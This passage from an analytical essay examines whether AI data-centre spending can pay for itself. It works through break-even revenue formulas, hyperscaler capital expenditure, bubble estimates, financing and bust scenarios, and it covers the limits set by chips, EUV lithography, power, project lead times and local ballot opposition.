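A data-centre owner breaks even when its revenue covers its running costs, replaces equipment as it wears out and gives investors the return they require. A rough formula for the revenue it needs each year is:

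revenue = capital × (required return + 1 / asset life) / share of revenue left after running costs

Suppose an owner invests $1 trillion in equipment that lasts five years. Its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, and 60 per cent of its revenue is left after it pays for electricity, staff and repairs. It needs revenue of $1 trillion × (0.10 + 0.20) / 0.60 = $500 billion a year. Of that, $200 billion covers running costs, $200 billion replaces equipment and $100 billion goes to investors.

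| Asset life | Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion, 10% return | Yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion, 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $722 billion | $806 billion |
| 4 years | $583 billion | $667 billion |
| 5 years | $500 billion | $583 billion |
| 6 years | $444 billion | $528 billion |
| 10 years | $333 billion | $417 billion |
| 20 years | $250 billion | $333 billion |

The formula is a little too strict, because it charges a return on the full $1 trillion every year even though the owner gradually recovers its capital. With equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, the owner would need about $440 billion a year instead of $500 billion. But the formula also assumes that an old chip earns as much as a new one. If new chips offered 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and rents on old chips fell to match, the owner would need about $730 billion in the first year, because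 it would collect only $190 billion in the fifth. For now, the chip shortage of 2026 has kept rents on old chips from falling this way.

Real data centres mix short-lived and long-lived assets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its latest spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years on average, that mix needs about $375 billion a year per $1 trillion spent. If the servers are worth replacing after four years, the figure rises to about $465 billion. The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that assuming a long life makes current profits look better even if the servers lose their value sooner.

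### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their guidance for the whole year totals $720–740 billion. They have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion that year.

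The table below combines the October guidance with figures from Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). In June, they estimated each company's 2027 spending from its contracts, lease commitments and public statements. The 2026 forecast for Oracle also comes from their paper.

| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 guidance ($ billion) | 2027 estimate ($ billion) | What the figures cover |
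|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 220 | 285 | Includes warehouses and delivery |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 | 255 | Cash spending |
| Microsoft | 65 | 170 | 250 | Includes finance leases; 2025 is the year to June |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 195 | Includes repayments on finance leases |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | 105 | Leaves out chips that customers supply; 2025 is the year to May |
| Total | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 | |

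Published totals for 2026 differ partly because they cover different companies and date from different months. Wachter and Wachter's own total for these five is $755 billion, which includes the increases in guidance that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have announced since. Goldman Sachs gets $765 billion by starting from expected chip sales and adding the cost of the buildings and power those chips would need. Epoch AI's worldwide figure of nearly $1 trillion is an annual rate, which is higher than the year's total while spending is rising.

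All of the company totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about 65 per cent of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter. But the table omits xAI and the smaller firms that rent out AI chips, which Wachter and Wachter say spent about $38 billion in 2025.

The four largest companies roughly doubled their spending in 2026. Even if they spent the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects in 2027, their spending would grow less than 1.4-fold, much more slowly than in 2026.

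Even if annual spending stayed flat, a company would need much more revenue. If it spends $730 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, it owns $730 billion of equipment after the first year and $3.65 trillion after the fifth. By the formula, the revenue it needs rises from $365 billion to $1.8 trillion a year.

### What the pessimists calculate

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at Stanford, have argued since 2025 that AI is in a financial bubble. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), they estimate that the five companies in the table and SpaceX have together spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. Axios reported the $923 billion difference as a gap of nearly $1 trillion.

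Most of the equipment is new and has years of work ahead of it, so that gap is not a loss. Suppose a company spent $200 billion in 2024, $400 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026, and each year's equipment began earning the break-even amount, 50 cents per dollar a year, one year after purchase. By the end of 2026 the company would have earned $400 billion, leaving a gap of $800 billion, yet it would be exactly on course for a 10 per cent return. Compared with that example, the six companies are behind by about $120 billion, which is worrying but much less so than the full gap.

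Bernstein and Cummings's more useful numbers come from a discounted cash flow model, which counts a dollar of future revenue as worth less than a dollar today. The model takes the investment as given and solves for the revenue that would repay it. The six companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even on what they have already spent, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. Next year alone they need $520–850 billion, about 3 to 4.5 times this year's AI revenue.

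Peck (2026), summarizing Bernstein and Cummings's work in the Axios article *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, wrote that the companies' AI revenue would have to grow three- or fourfold every year for a decade. Bernstein and Cummings's own text applies the tripling to only one year. Their figures imply AI revenue of about $180 billion this year. Tripling that ten times would give more than $10,000 trillion a year, nearly 90 times the world's annual output.

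They do make a ten-year estimate that adds the companies' planned spending. The six would invest $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030 and need $13.1–18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. Revenue growth of 35 to 41 per cent a year from $180 billion would bring in that much. The required growth is actually faster, because later revenue is worth less and the chips must recover their cost while they are still useful, but it is far slower than tripling every year.

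*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, October 2026) compares the pair's earlier work with several independent estimates. The estimates are fairly close, with AI having to bring in an extra $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030, five or six times its current revenue on the most generous count. That count implies current revenue of about $500 billion, far above the $180 billion in their September analysis. To reach the middle of the range in four years, revenue would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year from the higher base or 2.0-fold from the lower one. Both rates are below the 2.35-fold yearly growth that would let developers keep paying for larger training systems at the recent pace.

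Other estimates are lower, sometimes because they assume the equipment lasts much longer. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy report, J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of investment over five years and thinks $650 billion of yearly revenue would justify it. Even with no running costs, that revenue would provide a 10 per cent return only if the assets lasted 33 years. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, as reported in *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

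The $10.3 trillion figure that press coverage often mentions alongside these estimates is a projection of costs, not a revenue gap. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), presented at the Brookings Institution in September, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. The United States would complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, for about $7.5 trillion, and the remaining $2.8 trillion would go to projects that finish later. The total is 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

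Under the break-even formula, each gigawatt has to earn about $17 billion a year if computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20. The 183 gigawatts would have to earn about $3.2 trillion a year for the United States alone. That is close to the October estimates for 2030, although it is based on construction costs instead of company accounts.

### A productivity estimate that newspapers misread

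Wachter and Wachter ask what managers must believe for their spending to make sense. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, which the model treats as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. With a four-year asset life, a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so they must have owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion. The model assumes that the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector. The increase in productivity that would just justify the spending is then:

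(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

The other two numbers in the formula account for equipment wearing out. In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises by $1.5 trillion, from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion, by the end of 2027.

In the paper, 2.7 measures a jump in productivity that managers appear to believe has already happened. Scott (2026), in *MIT Warns Hyperscalers Must Nearly Triple Productivity By 2030*, presented it as a target that the companies have to reach by 2030 to break even. Scott also wrote that the calculation accounts for a required return of 15 per cent, but that return, which the paper assumes elsewhere, cancels out of the 2.7. The headline credits MIT, but Jessica Wachter is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

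The paper therefore does not establish whether the investment is sound. It notes that managers may be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Competition can also lead each company to invest as if it would win a market that it will have to share. The jump needed to justify spending, calculated separately for each company, ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle.

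In one of the paper's scenarios, managers are right about the jump but no further jump follows. Yearly investment eventually falls to $441 billion, about 60 per cent below the estimate for 2027, because companies have built what they need and are only replacing it. Spending can therefore fall a long way without anyone having made a bad investment. This result matters more for the waiting-for-hardware scenario than the 2.7 figure does.

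### Why others expect a return

Morgan Stanley estimates returns of 25 to 46 per cent, depending on the business model. To earn that much on equipment that lasts five years, an owner who keeps 60 per cent of revenue after running costs needs between $0.75 and $1.10 of revenue a year for each dollar invested. On Bernstein and Cummings's figures, the six companies now take in about $0.15 a year per dollar, although much of their equipment has only just started running or is not yet running.

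Goldman Sachs takes a more moderate view. Peck reports that the bank finds AI revenue still below what the largest data-centre owners need to break even, but expects them to earn a return eventually. Its baseline has AI capital expenditure rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or only 16% a year. This projection is based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales rather than demand for AI, so it cannot show that the companies will recover their spending.

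The costs in the formula explain only part of the disagreement. With a four-year life, a 15 per cent return and half of revenue left after running costs, $1 trillion of capital requires $800 billion of revenue a year. With a six-year life, an 8 per cent return and 70 per cent of revenue left, it requires about $350 billion. Amazon says its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and two years of growth at that pace would nearly cover the 2.3-fold difference between these figures.

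The two camps differ mainly over how soon revenue will arrive and who will receive it. Cummings told Axios that trillions of dollars of profit will be available, but not on the "super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require. Bernstein and Cummings cite electricity, which supplied 5 per cent of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI use is spreading quickly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. It also finds little effect on national productivity so far. Optimists can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, far faster than factories adopted electric motors.

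What counts as AI revenue is also open to dispute. Meta sells little AI directly but uses it to sell advertising, and Amazon says customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary storage and networking. Counting these sales makes the investment look better. Some of the direct revenue is weaker than it looks because it comes from developers that the data-centre owners partly own. Bernstein and Cummings say excluding this revenue would raise the amount the companies still have to earn.

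The return investors require may also change. Peck notes that Bernstein and Cummings assume the cost of capital will not rise meaningfully, even though interest rates are rising.

### Borrowing, supplier money and OpenAI

The largest technology companies paid for most of the early boom out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, but those profits no longer cover the spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the past year, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative for all of them except Microsoft.

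Outside investors are making up the difference. In an earlier draft of the Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion in investment from 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside capital. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money without going through a bank, would supply about $800 billion. Much of the debt is secured on buildings and power systems, and loans against these assets often cover 70 to 80 per cent of their cost.

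For example, Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the cost. Meta will rent the site on four-year leases starting in 2029 and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the shortfall.

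The loan costs at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, or over $5 billion in extra interest. In return, Meta keeps both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, although it will have to honour one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the largest data-centre owners have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion are not on their balance sheets. These figures exclude purchase commitments, which had reached $924 billion at Alphabet alone by the end of September.

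Lenders have also been willing to back developers with little revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged, so they were betting on future growth.

OpenAI has not yet shown comparable growth to match its plans. In September 2025, those plans called for about 7 gigawatts of computing power. At $17 billion a year per gigawatt, the owners of that capacity would need about $120 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's present revenue. Wachter and Wachter list a further commitment to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips, starting in 2027. The investment newsletter A Letter a Day estimates that OpenAI will need $115–218 billion in new capital through 2029, too much for any single share sale.

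Suppliers such as Nvidia and the cloud companies have provided a good deal of the developers' capital. This lets a developer grow ahead of its revenue in good times, but in a downturn the supplier receives fewer orders from the developer and its stake in the developer loses value.

In *Financing the AI boom*, Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judge the risks to financial stability to be moderate, but they warn that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. According to PREA Quarterly (2026), an earlier worry that many loans would fall due together has eased because developers now finance data centres by selling bonds.

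### How a bust would unfold

A bust could begin while AI revenue was still rising, if it rose less than investors expected. A large developer might miss its sales target and fail to raise money, as OpenAI nearly has. It would then ask its cloud providers to delay its contracts, and they would have to lower their own forecasts.

Capital would then become more expensive, as share prices fell and lenders asked for higher interest or a larger deposit. If the required return rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the break-even revenue for $1 trillion of five-year equipment would rise from $500 billion to $583 billion, just as expected revenue was falling. Projects that had looked profitable would no longer be worth starting. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows that a loss of confidence can cause the crash that investors fear, because high valuations sustain the investment.

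Orders would then fall much further than demand. A company with $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years has to replace $200 billion of it next year. If it also wants to expand its capacity by half, it orders another $500 billion, for a total of $700 billion. If it decides it already has enough, its orders fall by 71 per cent, to $200 billion, even though its customers use as much computing as before.

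The fall could be larger if revenue stopped growing. Generative AI brings in something like $200 billion a year, which by the formula supports $400 billion of five-year equipment. Replacing a fifth of that each year costs $80 billion, about a ninth of what the four largest companies are spending in 2026, though they also use their chips for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Budgets would probably still have to fall a long way before levelling off, so the flat budget in the waiting-for-hardware scenario is an optimistic assumption for the first few years after a crash.

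Contracts would slow the process. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments cannot cancel everything at once, and a half-finished data centre is usually worth finishing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies that run short of work to move what they have from rented sites to ones they own, so specialist landlords and their lenders would suffer early. Without Meta's loan guarantee, a fall of little more than 10 per cent in the value of the Hyperion site would wipe out the owners' stake. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller chip-rental firms, Alphabet and Microsoft could cover large losses with profits from their other businesses.

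The damage would spread beyond AI. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argues that this would happen mainly because households would lose wealth as shares fell and because spending on construction and equipment would drop. He considers the harm from fragile financing much harder to assess. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4 per cent of American GDP in 2026, so halving it would cut spending by 1.2 per cent of GDP, although part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers.

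### Railways, fibre and ageing chips

Earlier infrastructure booms often ruined their investors but left something useful behind. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and railway construction across the United States slumped. The railway opened its main line ten years later. After the telecoms crash of 2000, much of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing that boom with the present one, concludes that the network companies were right that the world would need the cables, but their investors lost money.

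| American investment boom | Average yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

AI data centres differ from railways and cable networks in how long their assets last. An owner of track or buried cable can wait a decade for customers, but AI chips would be obsolete by then. The accounting firm PwC estimates in its *Data centre outlook* that owners have to replace this equipment every four to six years, whereas spending on earlier networks tailed off once they were built. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of the cost, are long-lived like railways.

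A later owner could still use that third. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a company that took over an empty data centre with a working power supply would pay $28 billion for a gigawatt of new chips, instead of $41 billion for a complete campus. The same budget would buy nearly 1.5 times as much computing, about the gain from one year of hardware progress. The saving would be smaller if the new chips needed more power or cooling than the old building could supply.

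Existing chips would keep research going for a few years, because an owner who has already paid for its equipment does better to rent it out at any price above running costs than to switch it off. In the worked example, running costs are 40 per cent of break-even revenue, so rents could fall by up to 60 per cent from the break-even level. At the lowest rent, a research budget would buy 2.5 times as much computing, and a budget cut by 60 per cent would buy as much as before. The 2.5-fold increase is roughly what nearly three years of hardware progress would provide.

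Most of the surplus would also be fairly new. If a crash came at the end of 2027, about three quarters of what the five companies had invested since 2024 would be in assets less than two years old. Servers that last five or six years would still be running in 2031 or later. Researchers might have more computing power in 2029 than in 2027, especially if paying customers had cut back, and could run experiments that were too expensive during the boom.

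Developers would still need money for staff and running costs, and some would fail before they could benefit. Alphabet and Meta could carry on most easily because they own their chips and have profits from other businesses. But cheap rents would also discourage anyone from buying new chips, so the stock of chips would stop growing and then shrink as machines wore out. By the early 2030s, developers would again have to pay enough to cover the full cost of new equipment, and AI revenue would have to meet the break-even test it had failed before the crash.

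## Limits on chips, power, construction and political consent

Even if AI revenue meets the break-even test, developers still need chips, electricity, finished buildings and permission to use them. Developers can buy more of the first three, but only after a delay, which is longest for chips.

### Advanced chip capacity

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used its most advanced production lines mostly for mobile phone chips, so AI chip output could multiply by switching existing lines to AI chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI now uses around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. That share can double only once, after which AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

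Most new AI chips use a TSMC process called N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027. That increase alone would raise AI chip output by more than 40 per cent, but going from 86 to 100 per cent would add only another 16 per cent. Later AI chips will move to N2, TSMC's next process, and compete for capacity with phone chips, which are already moving there.

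TSMC cannot quickly make more N3 wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, because it has run out of dust-free cleanroom space for the machines. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. Diverting wafers from phone chips would help only a little. A quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if there were enough memory for them.

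Memory is scarce too. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory and will soon take nearly four times. Memory makers also lack cleanroom space. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that they have little reason to switch more production to high-bandwidth memory unless AI companies pay more. Chiam and colleagues calculate that even a 50 per cent cut in consumer device sales would free only about 14 per cent of the world's memory supply.

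### The lithography limit

In the longer run, the tightest limit is probably lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. According to 80,000 Hours, ASML working flat out might allow only 20 per cent more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30 per cent a year, the computing power of each year's output would grow by:

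1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56-fold a year

At that rate a tenfold increase takes 5.2 years, compared with 2.1 years at the threefold growth a year that 80,000 Hours gives for the world's AI compute today. The rate is only slightly faster than the 1.4-fold growth a year that Nesov expected from flat budgets, so compute could grow almost as slowly with unlimited money as it would if budgets stopped rising.

The 20 per cent figure comes from remarks by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 interview. (The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, is no relation.) Dylan Patel worked out how many EUV machines it takes to produce one gigawatt of Rubin chips a year, meaning enough chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre:

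- The chips need 55,000 N3 wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Other processors and memory bring the total to about 2 million.
- One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which allows about 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

The world had 250 to 300 of these machines at the start of 2026. Patel expected ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he still expected about 100 in 2030 and estimated how many gigawatts of AI compute the world would add each year. The table combines the two interviews, starting from 275 machines and assuming deliveries of 90 in 2028, 95 in 2029 and 100 in 2030.

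| Year | EUV machines at year end | Growth in machines | AI compute added | Share of EUV machines needed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 25% | 30 GW | 34% |
| 2027 | 425 | 23% | 50 GW | 45% |
| 2028 | 515 | 21% | 70 GW | 52% |
| 2029 | 610 | 18% | 90–100 GW | 56–62% |
| 2030 | 710 | 16% | no estimate | no estimate |

The number of machines grows by a little under 20 per cent a year from 2029. But AI's share of them is still rising then, so the amount of AI compute added grows by 29 to 43 per cent in 2029 before counting better chips, and 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold with chips that are 30 per cent better. On these figures, the full limit of 1.56-fold growth would apply only in the early 2030s, once AI was using most of the machines.

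The calculation leaves out improvements in the machines. According to Patel, ASML has more than doubled their capabilities since the early models. If the average machine handled 5 per cent more wafers each year, growth in chips would rise from 20 per cent to 26 per cent.

The limit also applies to the chips added each year, so growth in the total stock would slow more gradually. Suppose the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2028, and annual additions then grew only 1.56-fold a year. The total would grow 1.9-fold in 2029, 1.8-fold in 2030 and 1.7-fold in 2031, because each year's additions would still be large compared with the existing stock.

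### Plans and rival estimates

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says demand is "clearly outpacing supply", according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*. The article reports that AI alone has pushed the chip industry's growth from about 7 per cent a year to more than 20 per cent. Growth of 20 per cent a year would be fast by the industry's past standards, though slow by those of AI.

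TSMC is also investing more. In January it planned capital expenditure of $52–56 billion for 2026, an increase of 27 to 37 per cent, according to TBPN Digest (2026). But new factories take years to produce chips, and the same summary reports that TSMC's capital expenditure had grown just 10 per cent since 2022 while its revenue grew 50 per cent. TSMC also plans to start a new process in 2029 using its existing type of EUV machine instead of ASML's more expensive successor, according to The Standard's *TSMC shows smaller faster chips without a pricey new tool from ASML*. Chips can therefore keep improving without the successor, though TSMC will still need more machines of the existing type.

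The energy analysts Enverus expect the industry to make 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, according to EnergyNow (2026). This is far below Patel's forecast and looks too low. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, which at $41–50 billion a gigawatt would already pay for 20 to 24 gigawatts. The same calculation suggests that Patel's 30 gigawatts for 2026 is somewhat high.

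Enverus also estimates that AI used only 20 to 25 per cent of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30 per cent in 2030. If so, AI chip output could triple by displacing other products, though many of the EUV machines making those products are in memory factories or on older production lines that AI companies could not easily take over.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in 2025 that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on that prediction but expects slower growth, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. Patel's figures imply about 295 gigawatts at the end of 2029. Adding the remaining 140 in a single year would take about three quarters of the world's EUV machines.

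### Why money widens the limit slowly

Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing they make possible each year costs about $50 billion. AI companies could clearly afford more machines. Dwarkesh Patel argued in the second interview that with returns this large, someone would find a way to expand production.

Dylan Patel agreed in principle but thought it would take years. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, where probably fewer than a thousand specialists make them. Thousands of other firms supply parts. Many have lived through earlier booms and busts, so they expand less than their customers ask. At the time of the first interview, Zeiss did not think it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but a few months later it did. Patel thought that paying Zeiss $10 billion, and paying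 other suppliers similar amounts, would make a difference, but did not expect anyone to offer this before 2029.

New machines also need factory space. According to Epoch AI, upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, and planning, building and starting up a new one takes four to five. A very large order placed in 2027 would therefore increase chip output mainly from about 2031.

Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts of AI compute in 2029, mostly with domestic chips, but that this would do only as much work as about 20 gigawatts of American chips. A war over Taiwan would do more damage than any of the ordinary limits, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Developers could keep using the chips they already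 had, but new supply might take a couple of years to resume.

### Power

The AI industry's demand for electricity has grown faster than many forecasters expected. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that AI would use 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, or 2.4 per cent if its use doubled every year. Patel now expects over 200 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2028. Running 200 gigawatts at full power all year would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours, nearly 7 per cent of the world demand that Epoch projected for 2030.

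Patel says about 70 per cent of new AI capacity goes to the United States, which would be about 105 of the 150 gigawatts Patel expects from 2026 to 2028. 80,000 Hours cites a projection that the country will add almost 160 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2024 and 2028, so the new data centres would need about two thirds of it. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to at least 40 per cent.

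Ordinary power stations would take too long to build to meet a sudden increase in demand. Large American plants have taken two to six years to construct, although Epoch expects two to three for AI projects. Federal environmental reviews took another four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A developer can avoid some of the wait for the grid by installing gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, beside the data centre. It can also spread a training run over several sites, so no single site has to supply the roughly 10 gigawatts that Epoch projects for the largest runs of 2030.

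The price of electricity is unlikely to stop AI companies from building data centres. A data centre that draws one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $700 million at an assumed price of $80 each. That is about 4 per cent of the roughly $17 billion a year the owner needs to break even. If the price tripled, the owner would need about 8 per cent more revenue. Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt on the capacity that serves its customers, so it could easily absorb the increase. Few other large users of electricity could pay three times the normal price, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power.

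Power, a major worry in 2025, now appears to be a shorter-lived problem than chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that the shortage was in chips rather than power, according to Stratechery. Patel expects ASML to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029, because companies can build data centres and power supplies faster than chip factories.

### Longer projects, slower growth

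Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because bigger projects take longer. In the early 2010s, a developer could rent the chips it needed within days. Today it has to wait for a data center to be built, then perhaps a power station, and eventually a chip factory.

| What the developer has to do | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
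| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch estimated from these figures that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. Investors are reluctant to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to see what one step earns before they fund the next, and larger projects make them wait longer to find out.

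OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around the end of 2030, after 5.3 rounds of 2.2-fold growth. Under Epoch's rule, each round takes log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34 years, or about four months, longer than the one before. The first five rounds would take 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and the remaining third of a round about 0.9, for a total of 9.3 years. That moves the date to late 2034, close to Epoch's own estimate of 2035.

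So far the industry has grown much faster than the rule predicts. According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. He expects them together to take 40 to 50 per cent of the 50 gigawatts added worldwide in 2027. Each would then have 15 to 18 gigawatts, worth $750–900 billion at $50 billion a gigawatt, and each would pass $1 trillion in 2028. Part of the gap between the rule and these figures comes from Epoch's starting figure, which looks low if OpenAI had 2 gigawatts half a year later. Much of the compute would also be rented, so the two companies can grow partly by taking capacity that others had already started to build.

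But investors also did not wait as the rule assumes. Revenue rose so fast that they committed to the next projects before the current ones were finished, and some builders shortened lead times. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and Amazon has completed data centres in eight months. Epoch had listed both possibilities as reasons the effect might be weaker. The rule could still hold for the next stage, since chip factories cannot yet be built as quickly as these data centres.

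The lead-time rule predicts what cautious investors will actually do. Two studies that seem to contradict it assumed that investors would be willing to pay, and examined whether anything would make the growth in training compute impossible to sustain. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that training compute can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP on hardware costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI had earlier found that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then.

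The two findings also differ in scope, because the rule applies to all the compute a developer has, while *AI in 2030* is mainly about single training runs. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI chips while it was running. If training compute grew fivefold a year and total installed compute grew 2.3-fold, that share would roughly double every year and reach 100 per cent in just under five years. Training runs can therefore grow faster than chip production until about 2030, but not for much longer, and other developers and paying customers would object well before one run used every chip.

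Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, expected the slowdown to start sooner. They discussed growth falling from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once training runs stopped getting longer, but still thought someone would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Five years of threefold growth from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4 in 2025 would give 1.2 × 10²⁹, just over that level.

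### Local opposition

AI companies' ability to outbid others for power has made them unpopular with their neighbours. On 3 November 2026, people in ten American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Mahoney also found anger about pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

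A few dozen towns can do little to limit national capacity, because a company that loses in one place can build in another. It does lose time, though, and may have to restart a project that takes one to two years. State decisions matter more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end their sales tax exemption. One research group estimates that the exemption costs nearly $3.3 billion. Patel also mentions a ban in New York and a proposal in Ohio that would make data centres pay their neighbours' property taxes.

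Taxes and payments to residents would probably not slow the industry much. Even if a developer had to pay an extra $1 billion per gigawatt, the cost of building would rise by only about 2 per cent. Such payments might even help the industry by making data centres more popular. Developers could not pay to avoid a ban, however. If several large states passed one, developers would have to move projects to other states or abroad, and growth would slow while they found land and power there.

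### Slowing down by choice

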